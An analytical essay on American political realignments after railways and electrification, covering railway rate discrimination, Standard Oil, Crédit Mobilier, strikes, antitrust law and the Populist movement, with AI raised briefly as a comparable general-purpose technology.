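# Political realignment after railways and electrification, and its lessons for AI

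## What is a political realignment, and how could a technology cause one?

A political realignment is a lasting change in the groups that support each party, or in the groups that government answers to. Political scientists usually place two in the United States between the Civil War and the Second World War, one around the presidential election of 1896 and the other around that of 1932. Railways and electricity remade the American economy in the same decades. Railways tied farms to distant markets and left farmers dependent on the companies that owned the track. Electricity had similar effects on factories and towns, and eventually on homes. Both industries produced very large firms and provoked organised anger, and in both cases the federal government gained new powers. It created a commission to police railway rates in 1887, and in the 1930s it began regulating the companies that owned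 electric utilities and built its own dams and power lines.

Whether the technologies caused the realignments is harder to establish than the dates suggest. AI has revived interest in the question. Ding and Dafoe (2023) open *Engines of power*, a study of technology and military strength, with the common phrase "AI is the new electricity", and complain that scholars in their own field mention the comparison without examining it.

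### General-purpose technologies

Electricity and AI may both be what economists call general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these criteria in the 1990s. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) measures them by how much of each industry adopts the technology, how far its price falls, and how many patents, trademarks and new firms appear while it spreads. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree.

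Electricity qualifies easily. Jovanovic and Rousseau date its era over thirty-five years, from 1894, when it supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, to about 1929, when adoption levelled off and nearly 70 per cent of households had a connection. Their start date leaves out some early history, such as the central power station Thomas Edison opened in New York in 1882. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) puts the effect on overall productivity about five decades after the first dynamos fit for industry, which appeared in the 1870s. Factories were part of the reason for the delay. Textile mills at first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts that steam had turned, and the larger gains came only with machines that had their own motors, which spread after 1915.

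Railways are hard to classify as a general-purpose technology. Lists of such technologies tend to include steam power, as the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) does, and to leave out the railway, which was one application of steam. Railways kept improving, and nearly every trade that shipped goods came to use them, but they do only one job, transport. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft engines for this reason, and the same reasoning could exclude the locomotive. The classification matters less for politics, because a technology's political weight depends on how many people cannot do without it, and a wheat farmer far from any river could not do without the railway. Railways spread more slowly than electricity. The first American lines opened about 1830, and the network kept growing until the First World War. Steam power in general was also slow to have an effect.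 The historian Nicholas Crafts found that its productivity gains in Britain came only after 1830, decades after James Watt's engine.

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports that finding and thinks AI is likely to be a general-purpose technology as well. It has uses in many fields, and it is also a new method of invention, so it fits the third criterion unusually well. Ding and Dafoe say only that AI is "plausibly" a general-purpose technology. Kishtainy called its contribution to productivity modest so far, though that judgement is a year old and AI changes by the month. He expected the gains to arrive faster than those of steam or electricity. But a cheap technology does not necessarily spread fast. The relative price of computing fell by a factor of about 10,000 after 1960, against roughly ten for electricity, yet the personal computer reached American households no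 faster than electric wiring had.

The slowness mattered politically because it left some people without the technology for years while their neighbours had it. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the gaps between industries were widest in the middle of electrification, around 1919, when printing was far ahead and other industries had barely begun. Companies also found rural households hard to reach.

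### Critical elections and their critics

The study of realignments goes back to V. O. Key, a Harvard political scientist who noticed that a few American elections changed voting patterns in later ones. In *A Theory of Critical Elections*, Key (1955) called an election critical when voters cared unusually deeply, turned out in large numbers, and split along new lines that lasted. The central feature of a critical election was a realignment "both sharp and durable".

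Using little more than town election returns, he ranked Massachusetts towns by how far the Democratic share of the presidential vote had moved between 1920 and 1928, then followed the towns at each extreme from 1916 to 1952. The two groups diverged in 1928, when the Democrats ran Al Smith, a Catholic. Industrial, Catholic, immigrant places such as Somerville, next to Boston, went Democratic, while Protestant farming towns such as Ashfield, population 860, moved the other way. The gap was still there in 1952. The average Democratic share rose from 29.5 to 55.7 per cent in cities of 50,000 or more, but by two points in towns of under a thousand people.

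Key then applied the method to the 1932 election in New Hampshire. The towns that swung hardest to Franklin Roosevelt that year had mostly returned, a few elections later, to their 1928 position relative to other towns, which shows that a large swing can be temporary.

The election of 1896 followed yet another pattern. The Republican William McKinley beat William Jennings Bryan, whom both the Democrats and the People's Party (the Populists) had nominated. Bryan drew on farmers' anger at banks and railways. Contrary to legend, Key found that New England voters did not split into haves and have-nots. The Democratic share fell by 17 to 21 points in Massachusetts towns of every size, from farm villages to mill cities, and the party stayed down across New England until at least 1916. Outside the South, the states that turned most sharply against the Republicans were Colorado, Idaho, Montana and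 Nevada. Their average Republican share fell from 38 to 18 per cent, but was 58 per cent by 1904. These figures suggest that the lasting change of 1896 was in the East, and that the western revolt was over within two elections.

E. E. Schattschneider and Walter Dean Burnham later greatly expanded this idea. *Populists at the Polls* (Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues, 2017) recounts Schattschneider's view that the 1896 result "determined the nature of American politics from 1896 to 1932". The Democrats elected one president in that period, Woodrow Wilson, and only because the Republicans had split. Turnout fell from about 80 per cent of potential voters to about 49 per cent in 1924, and the political and business establishment no longer had much to fear from popular opposition. Burnham widened the definition to include simultaneous changes in turnout, third parties, polarisation and public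 policy. Many versions also held that realignments come at regular intervals, and the standard dates of 1860, 1896 and 1932 are exactly thirty-six years apart. Merrill, Grofman and Brunell (2008) give the example of the elder Arthur Schlesinger, who forecast in 1924 that the conservative mood would last until about 1932.

David Mayhew's *Electoral Realignments* (2002) examined fifteen claims about realignment and concluded that American elections, parties and policy had never followed the schedule the theory predicted. He accepted a realignment in 1932, doubted the one in 1896, and found none since 1932. *Critical Elections in Historical Perspective*, which uses county returns and party registration, is more critical. It finds that voters did not move as the theory predicted in either the 1890s or the 1930s.

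Campbell (2006), in *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004*, answered by defining a realignment more narrowly, as a durable and substantial shift in the two parties' national strength. To test for such shifts, he estimated the Democrats' average strength in each supposed era, then checked whether other starting dates, a one-off swing, or no change at all fitted the record better. The shift that began in 1894–96 moved about 6 points of the presidential vote and 11.5 per cent of House seats to the Republicans. The one that began in 1930–32 moved 10.5 points and 16 per cent of seats to the Democrats.

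The later result is solid. The earlier one depends on excluding the three-way election of 1912. With that year included, the presidential shift shrinks to about 4 points and could be chance. Campbell also found a big Democratic gain in the House in 1874, as the South emerged from Reconstruction, which is missing from the standard list of realignments. The shifts did not come at regular intervals, since they occurred in 1874, 1894 and 1930, followed by a slow one between 1968 and 1994.

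So Mayhew seems right about the regularities, but his critique does not refute the simpler idea that coalitions sometimes change and stay changed. The definition at the start of this section requires nothing more of elections. Its second half, about which groups government answers to, covers changes that vote counts miss, because a group can gain influence over government while its candidates lose. This looser definition is easier to satisfy, which is a real weakness, so durability has to be a strict condition. A protest that lifts one candidate and then fades, like New Hampshire's in 1932, does not meet it.

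### From a technology to a realignment

If a technology does cause a realignment, its effects have to travel from the economy into politics somehow. One possible route has five links:

1. A few firms come to control something that many other people need.
2. The gains and losses fall unevenly.
3. The losers organise.
4. Government gains new powers over the firms.
5. The settlement creates new supporters, who vote and lobby to keep it.

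Any step in the chain can fail. For example, the losers may be too scattered to organise, or a new law may not benefit anyone enough for them to defend it.

In the first link, control often starts with costs. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, usually because fixed costs are very high. Suppose a railway line costs $1 million a year to keep open, however much it carries, plus $1 for each ton. If the district ships a million tons a year, a single line covers its costs at $2 a ton, while two lines that split the traffic need $3. Competition between the two is unlikely to last, because either company would rather carry a ton for $1.10 than lose it. At that price both lose money until one buys the other or they agree on rates. Customers end up with one supplier, and breaking it up would make the service more expensive, which is why governments have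 often regulated such firms or taken them over.

Firms can also get control by agreement. In the original trust, the owners of rival companies handed their shares to one set of trustees, who ran all the companies as a single business. Americans soon used the word for any dominant combination, whatever its legal form. A trust could underpay its suppliers as well as overcharge its customers, and tobacco farmers complained that the American Tobacco Company underpaid them. A trust doesn't necessarily reduce costs, so a government may be able to break one up without making consumers worse off.

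A common carrier is a business with a legal duty to serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms. English courts imposed this duty on carters and ferrymen long before railways existed. It applies whether or not the business is a monopoly, and it limits how owners may use their control without taking away their ownership. The duty leads towards the fourth link because someone has to decide what "reasonable" means, and if judges are too slow, the obvious next step is to set up a commission.

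### Two depressions as rival causes

Campbell dates the two standard realignments to 1894 and 1930, the first congressional elections after depressions began in 1893 and 1929. Voters may simply have thrown out whoever was in office.

Matching dates are weak evidence that a technology caused a realignment. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule, the electric era ran from 1894, the year of the Republican surge, to about 1929, just before the Democratic one. But the 1894 match is not evidence that electrification caused the surge, because electricity then supplied only one per cent of the horsepower in a typical industry, too little to make anyone change party.

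The case for the panic of 1893 is strong. It brought bank failures, strikes and unemployment under a Democratic president, and in 1894, two years before Bryan's nomination, only one of New England's eight Democratic congressmen kept his seat. Key insisted that any account of 1896 must include the panic. But railway bankruptcies were part of the panic, so railways may have moved votes through a financial bust, without any of the five links. Eichengreen and colleagues also suggest that the strong recovery by 1896 hurt Bryan, who was running as the candidate of discontent. If a slump hurt the Democrats in 1894 and a recovery hurt them in 1896, the economy is a somewhat less convincing explanation, because it could be made to fit either result.

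The best evidence about the realignment after 1929 comes from other countries. Larry Bartels writes on the political science blog The Monkey Cage that voters in many countries replaced their governments during the Depression with the opposition, whether left or right. They chose conservatives in Britain and Australia, social democrats in Sweden, Nazis in Germany, and, in the Canadian province of Alberta, followers of a radio preacher with unorthodox ideas about money. Whichever party held office when the economy recovered then dominated for a decade or more. Bartels and Christopher Achen also found that Roosevelt's gains in 1936 came mostly in states where incomes grew strongly that year. If economic conditions fully explain these results, the New Deal's electricity policies made little difference to votes.

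Income growth probably doesn't explain the whole realignment. In *Policy and Performance in the New Deal Realignment*, Caughey, Dougal and Schickler (2020) analysed opinion polls from 1936 to 1952. Controlling for how people had voted in 1932, Roosevelt's supporters in 1936 were 18 points more likely than his opponent's to approve of the new old-age insurance. A state's liberalism around 1940 also predicts its presidential vote seventy years later at least as well as it predicts the 1940 result. They agree that income growth accounts for much of the early swing, and the polls start too late to show what moved voters in 1932. *The New Deal Realignment in Real Time* uses evidence of party loyalties at the time to argue that the Democrats gained a secure lead only through the Second World War and the prosperity after it.

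A national slump reaches most places at about the same time, while a technology reaches them at different times, so it may be possible to separate their political effects. If the technology mattered, then among places that a depression hit equally hard, those more exposed to a railway or a power company should have voted or organised differently. Eichengreen and colleagues made a similar comparison of counties in the 1896 election and found that Bryan did better where railway lines were sparse. The organising should also have started before the crash. Midwestern farmers were already campaigning against freight rates in the early 1870s, about twenty years before the depression of the 1890s, although another depression began in 1873, which makes this evidence less clear.

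## How did railways and trusts turn economic control into political power?

Farmers in the 1870s complained at least as loudly about unequal freight rates as about high ones. The economist K. D. Boyer points out that late nineteenth-century railway regulation focused on the structure of rates rather than their level. A town with a single railway sometimes paid more for a short trip than a distant city paid for a longer one over the same track. Charging customers different prices for similar service is called rate discrimination, and railways had a sound commercial reason for it.

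### Why the farm town paid more

Suppose a railway line costs $1,000 a day to keep open, plus $10 for each carload it hauls. It serves a city and a farm town. The city sends 50 carloads a day and will pay at most $20 for each, because rival carriers also serve it. The town sends 25 carloads a day and will pay up to $60 for each, because it has no other way to ship.

| Rates | Cars carried | Revenue | Cost | Daily result |
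|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 to the city, $60 to the town | 75 | $2,500 | $1,750 | $750 profit |
| $20 to everyone | 75 | $1,500 | $1,750 | $250 loss |
| $60 to everyone | 25 | $1,500 | $1,250 | $250 profit |

A law requiring equal rates would not help the farmers here, because the railway would give up the city traffic and keep charging the town $60.

The town isn't subsidising the city either. Each city car brings in $10 more than it costs to haul, which puts $500 a day towards the fixed costs. With that money, the railway could break even by charging the town $30, instead of the $50 it would need without the city. The town pays $60, which is more than it would cost to run the line for the town alone, and the extra goes to the owners.

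Arthur Twining Hadley's *Railroad Transportation* (1885) describes a real case in which a railway charged nearby growers more than distant ones. Oyster growers on the Delaware coast could afford to pay $1 per hundred pounds, but they had only enough oysters to fill half a car, and the railway lost money on a half-full car. It filled the rest with oysters from a more distant place, which had another route to market, at 75 cents. The local growers protested that they were paying more for the same service. But no single rate would cover the cost of the car, and they chose the higher rate over losing the service.

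The Harvard economist Frank Taussig added in 1891 that government-run railways priced in the same way, because they had the same kind of costs. Giocoli (2015), in *When Law and Economics Was a Dangerous Subject*, thinks Hadley and Taussig were right and that public anger drowned them out. He argues that a high rate on one route does not prove monopoly profit, and that the proper test compares the railway's total revenue with its total costs, including a normal return to investors. That is fair, but it justifies only the existence of a gap between the two rates, not its size. In the example, the town's rate could be anywhere from $30 to $60 without driving away traffic or bankrupting the line. Hadley himself thought that charging "what the traffic will bear" gave railways a dangerous power, which they often abused and which competition could not check.

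That leaves $750 a day in dispute between the town and the company, with no market to settle it. *The Transportation Problem*, a chapter in an old economics textbook, reports that some writers saw the power to set railway rates as, in effect, a power to tax. A legislature that capped the town's rate at $30 would wipe out the company's profit, so the company had a strong reason to care who sat in it.

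### Rate wars, pools and rebates

Where railways did compete, they tended to cut rates almost to the cost of haulage. In the example, the city's rate could drop from $20 to $11, and places like the farm town would then pay most of the track's cost. Hadley reports that in one rate war, railways carried cattle from Chicago to New York for a dollar a carload.

To stop these wars, railways formed pools, in which rivals agreed on a rate and divided the traffic. The best-documented pool is the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It set official rates of 12.5 to 40 cents per hundred pounds and gave each company a share of the market. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) used weekly records of the cartel in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*. According to the press of the time, the cartel held together in only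 203 of 328 weeks, including just 12 weeks in 1885. A later Senate report gives a total of 251 weeks. Unexpected movements in New York grain prices seem to have set off the breakdowns.

Pools were fragile because every member gained by cheating. If the agreed rate to the city is $20, a railway that secretly refunds $3 to a large shipper still makes $7 on each car it takes from its rival. These refunds, called rebates, became routine. Witnesses told a New York legislative inquiry, the Hepburn committee, that about half of the New York Central Railroad's business, and 90 per cent of its business at Syracuse, moved at special rates. One witness agreed that a shipper had only to ask for a special rate. Railways also practised "underweighing", in which they charged the full rate but billed for less weight than the customer shipped.

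Common carriers already had a legal duty to treat customers impartially, but it was hard for shippers to sue over rates they had never seen. Many merchants who suspected that a competitor had a rebate tried to get one themselves instead. Hadley considered secret rebates the worst kind of discrimination, because trade could adjust to published differences in rates between places but not to secret differences between competitors. Rebates also tended to go to the shippers who needed them least, since large shippers could threaten to take their business elsewhere.

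### Standard Oil, the trust and the holding company

John D. Rockefeller's oil-refining company, Standard Oil, gained more from this system than anyone. According to *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012), railways gave it rebates from 1868 and later also paid it drawbacks, which were payments on oil that its competitors shipped. A rebate might reflect real savings, because a refiner that ships large, regular loads is cheaper to serve. A drawback is much harder to defend, because Standard's large shipments didn't make its competitors' oil cheaper to carry.

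Granitz and Klein (1996) argue in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* that the railways helped Standard Oil take over other refineries as payment for running their cartel. The oil-carrying railways had agreed on how to share the traffic, but they were prone to cheat, as cartel members usually are. Standard policed the agreement by moving its shipments from one railway to another so that each kept its share. On this account, Standard got its monopoly from the railways, because a competitor could build a refinery far more easily than a railway.

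The first attempt failed because it was too blatant. In 1872 several railways signed contracts with the South Improvement Company, whose main shareholders included Rockefeller and his associates. The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, describes how oil producers organised a blockade until the railways cancelled the contracts. Pennsylvania then repealed the company's charter. Frank Kellogg, who later argued the federal government's case against Standard, told the Supreme Court that the railways kept paying the same rates by other means. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, a defence of the company, blames the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad for the scheme and finds no good evidence that Standard sold below cost to ruin its competitors. Both points may be right, but they don't explain away the drawbacks.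 By 1878, according to its early historian Gilbert Holland Montague, Standard controlled 95 per cent of the American oil business.

State corporation laws generally did not allow one company to own shares in another, so in 1882 Standard's lawyers created a trust that put about forty companies under nine trustees. The former shareholders received certificates that entitled them to a share of the combined profits. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company out of the trust in 1892, but by then New Jersey had changed its law to let corporations hold shares in other corporations. A holding company could now openly control other companies by owning their voting shares, and in 1899 Standard moved its shares into one in New Jersey. Its lawyers later argued that the move could not have restrained trade, because the same stockholders had controlled the same businesses before and after.

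New Jersey collected fees and taxes from the companies it attracted, while other states lost much of their control over firms operating within their borders. Electric utilities later built similar corporate structures with many more layers.

### Friends in Congress and the statehouses

Richard White, a historian at Stanford University, calls the political methods of these years "retail corruption", as quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The New Gilded Age* (2015). Companies mostly cultivated people who already held office rather than trying to decide elections. They used favours and financial tips, and bribes when those failed. The Senate was a partial exception, since state legislatures chose senators until 1913 and a company with friends in the legislature could help pick one.

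The largest prizes were land and credit. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific land and government loans to build a line to California. Their promoters then distributed bonds to influential friends, and Congress doubled the land grant. In *Capital Tracks* (The New Republic, 2011), a review of White's work, the historian Steven Hahn notes that the Union Pacific's share alone was as large as New Hampshire and New Jersey together.

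The Crédit Mobilier scandal is the best-documented case of how the companies then protected such gifts. The people who controlled Crédit Mobilier, a construction company, also controlled the Union Pacific. They had the railway pay Crédit Mobilier very high prices for building the line, and they collected the profits. One 1867 contract covered 667 miles for $47 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) concluded that any unreasonable profits were a fraud on the government, which had lent money to the railway and let other lenders be repaid first.

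Oakes Ames, who held the contract, was a congressman from Massachusetts. In December 1867 he began offering colleagues Crédit Mobilier shares at face value, when the owners thought them worth at least double. He wrote to another investor that he would place the shares "where it will do most good to us". He offered some on credit. William Kelley of Pennsylvania agreed to take ten shares and paid nothing. Within six months the dividends had covered the price with interest, and Ames gave him a cheque for the remaining $329. The investigators found the same facts for James Garfield, who later became president.

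Ames thought the railway already had all the laws it needed, and he was afraid of losing them. That same month Cadwallader Washburn of Wisconsin had introduced a bill to regulate rates on the Pacific railway, and the investigators believed Ames had it in mind. They found no evidence that the shares had changed how any member acted, and most of the buyers had supported the railway before they bought. Ames believed that men need no urging to look after their own property, so he gave members a financial interest in the railway. The effect on legislation is hard to prove because the shares were meant to keep the laws as they were.

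The committee cleared most members of corrupt motives but recommended expelling Ames and James Brooks, a New York Democrat who had put his shares in his son-in-law's name while serving as a government director on the Union Pacific's board. The House censured them instead. According to EBSCO's *Oakes Ames*, a brass band welcomed Ames home.

Free passes were a cheaper and far more common method. Hadley thought they mattered little financially but were a serious moral problem. So many officials expected free travel that he described them as blackmailing the railways, which suggests that officials and railways each put pressure on the other. The House investigators wrote that corporate influence was often so strong in state legislatures that it became "the ruling power of the State", but this was an opinion rather than a finding, since their inquiry covered Congress.

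### Troops in the strikes of 1877 and 1894

Railways could also call on government force. In July 1877, during the depression, the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut wages for the second time in a year. Its workers stopped the trains at Martinsburg, West Virginia, and the strike spread across much of the country. State militias struggled to contain it, and some militiamen sympathised with the strikers. Several governors asked President Rutherford Hayes for federal troops, and he sent them. About a hundred people died. The railways' importance to the public helped the companies. Hadley observed that the strikes raised the questions of whether a railway could stop providing a public necessity and whether its workers could use that necessity to press their demands. He thought the answer to both had to be no, but in 1877 the government used force only against the workers.

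By 1894 the railway companies could get federal troops without a governor's request. That summer the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, refused to handle trains with Pullman sleeping cars, in support of strikers at the Pullman works near Chicago. Richard Olney, the attorney general, obtained a court order against the boycott, and President Grover Cleveland sent the army to Chicago over the protests of the governor of Illinois. The Nation's *Trains in Vain*, a review of White's book, reports that Olney had been general counsel of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad and was still on its payroll while in office. He also coordinated the railways' strategy. The strike collapsed and Debs went to prison.

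Courts gave the companies a further advantage. By 1894 many railways were bankrupt and run by receivers whom federal courts had appointed. Strikers on those lines were defying a federal court as well as their employer, so a railway could be in a stronger position against its workers when it was bankrupt than when it was solvent.

### Powerful failures

Such cases are the basis of White's argument in *Railroaded* (2011), a history of the transcontinental lines drawn largely from the private letters of the men who ran them. He argues that these companies, which he calls "large, inept, but powerful failures", were politically strong partly because they were financially weak. They built through country with little freight to carry and borrowed far more than the traffic could repay. A company in that position depends on land grants, lenient terms for its government loans, and politicians who do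 not scrutinize its accounts.

Individuals could grow rich while their railway failed. The Central Pacific's owners turned about $275,000, only part of it their own, into a corporation with a nominal value of more than $135 million. As at the Union Pacific, they paid themselves through a construction firm. Bankrupt railways kept running in receivership, where they could stop paying interest, cut their rates and take traffic from solvent lines.

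The railway companies did not act together, and much of their lobbying was directed at one another. Novelists and cartoonists portrayed the railway as an octopus with a tentacle on every part of the state, but White instead described "fat men in an Octopus suit" who fought over the controls. His lecture *Corporations, Corruption, and the Modern Lobby* describes how Collis Huntington of the Central Pacific and Tom Scott, a rival promoter, fought in Washington over subsidies and credit, and built networks of political friends to do it.

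The argument has limits. Hahn objects that the transcontinentals were not just a swindle. Politicians in both parties had wanted a line to the Pacific since the 1840s, and Abraham Lincoln wanted one to hold California in the Union. Hahn thinks the real alternative was a publicly controlled railway, not the slower, smaller network that White prefers. William Huneke's 2012 review of *Railroaded* praises the research and the stories but calls the analysis weak. White also largely concedes that eastern lines such as the Pennsylvania were well managed, and Standard Oil was extremely profitable. So financial weakness explains why the western railways needed political support so badly, but it can't explain corporate power generally in this period. Other firms didn't need government to survive but had the money to influence politics. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign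 in 1896.

White's account helps explain why opponents of the railways often won elections in these years and then achieved little. A company with many friends in office could delay or weaken a law after losing the vote, and a rate bill that hurt one railway might suit a rival, which would then support it.

### What antitrust law changed

Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, three years after the Interstate Commerce Act had created a commission to oversee railway rates. The new law banned combinations "in restraint of trade" and made it a crime to monopolise interstate commerce. It had little effect on the trusts at first. In 1895 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover a company that controlled nearly all the country's sugar refining, because manufacturing was not commerce. Meanwhile, a lower court had used the act against Debs's union. The Supreme Court upheld his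 punishment on other grounds, but federal judges went on applying the act to unions for years.

In 1897 the Court did apply the law to railways, and struck down an agreement among western lines to fix rates. After the decision, companies could no longer agree on prices, but they could still merge, and the New Jersey holding company was a convenient way to do it.

James J. Hill and the banker J. P. Morgan fought E. H. Harriman for control of the Northern Pacific, which ran roughly parallel to Hill's Great Northern from the Great Lakes and the Mississippi to Puget Sound. They settled in 1901 by putting the shares of both lines into one holding company, Northern Securities. Theodore Roosevelt's government sued in 1902. Morgan went to the White House and suggested that his lawyer and the attorney general settle the matter between them, as he might have done with a business rival. Roosevelt refused.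 The government won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northern Securities Company v. United States* (1904), which extended antitrust law to holding companies that did not run trains themselves.

The remedy was mild. The holding company had to give up its railway shares, but it distributed them to its own stockholders, so Hill and Morgan remained the dominant owners of both lines. The two railways merged legally in 1970.

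In 1911, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the Standard Oil holding company to break up into more than thirty firms. The government's case had relied heavily on the rebates and drawbacks. *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* also established the "rule of reason", under which the Sherman Act forbids only undue restraints of trade. Judges would decide which restraints were undue, so a large firm that behaved acceptably could stay large. As with Northern Securities, the stockholders received a proportional share of each new company. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of each and became much richer as their share prices rose.

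Antitrust therefore weakened market power somewhat and political power less. The successor companies slowly began to compete, though Standard had already been losing its hold on refining as new oilfields opened in Texas and elsewhere. But when the same owners keep the pieces of a broken-up firm, they also keep the money and connections that gave them influence. Hahn concludes that railways and other large corporations won the nineteenth-century contest with their opponents for control of the state. The best evidence on the other side is Roosevelt's refusal to bargain with Morgan. After 1904 the owners of the largest companies knew that the federal government could take them to court and win, which had not been certain before.

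Other laws dealt with the companies' political methods. Congress restricted free railway passes in 1906 and banned corporate gifts to federal election campaigns in 1907. In 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment moved the election of senators from state legislatures to voters. Congress passed the first two measures before the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, and none of the three depended on a company's size.

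## Why did farmers turn against the railways, and what do the votes show?

Farmers had less money and fewer allies in Washington than the railways, but far more votes. From the late 1860s they formed a series of organisations to use those votes, each drawing members and ideas from the one before.

### From the Grange to the People's Party

Oliver Kelley founded the National Grange of the Patrons of Husbandry, a farmers' society, in 1867. Its members soon complained about freight charges, and in the early 1870s several Midwestern states passed the Granger laws, which limited what railways could charge. The Greenback party, which came next, focused more on the money supply. It wanted more greenbacks, the paper dollars the federal government had printed during the Civil War, in circulation so that prices would rise.

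The Farmers' Alliance of the 1880s tried to help farmers through business before it turned to elections. Many southern cotton farmers could borrow only from a local merchant, who lent against the coming crop and then bought it at a price he largely set. The Alliance started cooperatives to lend to members, sell them supplies and market their cotton. In 1888 the makers of jute cloth, the usual wrapping for cotton bales, formed a cartel and raised the price by more than 60 per cent just before the harvest. By the next harvest the Alliance had persuaded farmers to use cotton wrapping instead. But few mills could make the cotton cloth, the cotton exchanges still expected jute, and the cartel outlasted the Alliance.

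Most of the cooperatives had failed by the early 1890s. Eichengreen and colleagues note that historians still argue over whether low cotton prices or unfriendly banks were to blame. The cooperatives had nevertheless given farmers a network that worked just as well for politics. Its members disagreed over whether the government should own the railways or only regulate rates, and over whether money should be silver or paper. C. W. Macune, a leader of the southern Alliance, wrote in 1891 that anyone who tried to define its purposes was only giving his own opinion.

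A large meeting in Cincinnati in May 1891 called for a new party. Klein, Persson and Sharp (2023) describe the convention that followed in Omaha, Nebraska, on 4 July 1892 in *Populism and the First Wave of Globalization*. The organisers had planned for 1,776 delegates, after the year of American independence, and 1,366 came. Support was strongest in the West. New Englanders thought the demands too radical, and many white Southerners feared that a third party would endanger white supremacy by dividing the white vote.

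The delegates declared that "railroad corporations will either own the people or the people must own the railroads". In its platform, the Populist Party therefore called for the government to own and run the railways, the telegraph and the telephone. It also called for a graduated income tax and unlimited coinage of silver. Milestone Documents' *Populist Party* also lists postal savings banks, federal loans to farmers, stricter immigration laws and an eight-hour working day. Under the loan scheme, called the subtreasury plan, farmers would store their crops in government warehouses at harvest, when prices were lowest, borrow against them, and sell later.

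The Populists wanted different owners for the railway and the telegraph, but W. W. Norton's *The Populist Challenge* points out that they embraced both technologies, which made large cooperatives possible.

### Silver and the defeat of 1896

The silver plank came to overshadow the others. Until 1873 anyone could take silver to the mint and have it made into dollars, at a rate of sixteen ounces of silver to one of gold. Congress ended the practice that year. This made no difference at first, because silver was worth more on the open market, but new mines soon lowered its price. Under the old law, silver would then have flowed into the Treasury and the money supply would have grown. Instead the dollar rested on gold, and prices fell for two decades. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for $1 a bushel could have repaid the loan with 1,000 bushels at that price, but at 70 cents he needed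 about 1,430. Supporters of unlimited silver coinage, which they called free silver, said it would reverse the fall in prices.

In 1892 the Populist candidate for president, James B. Weaver, won 8.5 per cent of the vote and 22 of 444 electoral votes. He did best in western states where Grover Cleveland, the Democrat, got few votes, so it seemed that the Populists and the Democrats were competing for the same people. Four years later both parties nominated William Jennings Bryan, though with different running mates, and the farm revolt came closer to national power than at any other time. Bryan criticised freight rates, but he campaigned on silver and dropped public ownership of the railways, although the Omaha delegates had said that the people must either own the railways or be owned by them.

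Bryan won 46.7 per cent of the vote and 176 of the 224 electoral votes he needed. According to one old calculation, another 19,436 votes in the right states would have elected him. His defeat had broader causes, though. He carried only 12 of the 82 cities with more than 45,000 people, mostly in the South. Factory workers had reason to fear that higher prices would reduce what their wages could buy, and McKinley promised to protect their jobs with a high tariff (a tax on imports). Some employers warned that orders depended on a McKinley victory, and some fired workers who spoke up for Bryan. Farmers were divided too. Those around the Great Lakes sold more milk, pork and corn than wheat, had suffered less from drought, and mostly didn't support him.

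The tariff also paid for pensions, since it funded most of the federal budget. In the 1890s most older northern men born in the United States drew a Union army veteran's pension, worth about 30 per cent of average earnings. Veterans could see which party protected that income. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way an existing policy affects later voting and organisation. Eichengreen and colleagues had no county figures to test how many votes the pensions moved.

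### Were farmers really worse off?

Douglass North, an economic historian who later won a Nobel prize, thought that the farmers had misread their situation. Crop prices fell in the late nineteenth century, but so did the prices of what farmers bought, and he estimated that the real price of farm goods held steady or improved. Many economists came to agree. In Robert Whaples's 1995 survey of Economic History Association members, only 22 per cent of the economists accepted that the Midwestern protest was a reaction to farmers' worsening economic position, and 52 per cent rejected that view.

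The evidence on freight rates is messier, and papers disagree about what the main study, by Mark Aldrich, found. *The First Wave of Globalization and Electoral Populism in the United States* (Han and Milner, 2026) cites it as showing that rates were stable or broadly falling from 1865 to 1900. Klein and colleagues cite it as showing a downward trend that reversed between 1881 and 1897, and Eichengreen and colleagues cite it as showing that real costs rose steeply after 1880. The last two accounts agree and fit the dates of the Alliance and the People's Party, so Aldrich's study is weak evidence against the farmers' complaints about rates.

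A freight rate can also fall in dollars while rising as a share of the price of wheat. If a railway cuts its charge from 30 cents a bushel to 25 while wheat drops from $1 to 70 cents, freight rises from 30 per cent of the crop's value to nearly 36 per cent. Farmers in the Dakotas complained that freight took a third of the price of their wheat and as much as half the price of their corn and oats.

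Other historians accept North's averages but look for other causes of the farmers' anger. Robert Higgs stressed risk. A farmer on the plains often grew a single cash crop in a harsh climate, on borrowed money, for an overseas market, and one bad year could ruin him even if the average year was fine. Robert McGuire found that measures of instability in farming predicted unrest across fourteen northern states between 1866 and 1909. Foreclosures were fairly rare, but most farmers probably knew someone who had lost a farm, and protest was more likely in states with more foreclosures.

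Anne Mayhew argued that farmers resented commerce itself, because they had come to need money for everything and had to deal with railways, banks and grain merchants whose prices they couldn't influence. Klein and colleagues think the complaint was about fairness. Local newspapers printed the price of wheat in the big export markets, so farmers could see how much lower their local price was. In December 1890 wheat in the Dakotas fetched about 30 per cent less than in New York. A farmer may well have been richer than ten years earlier and still felt cheated by that gap, particularly if only one railway served the town.

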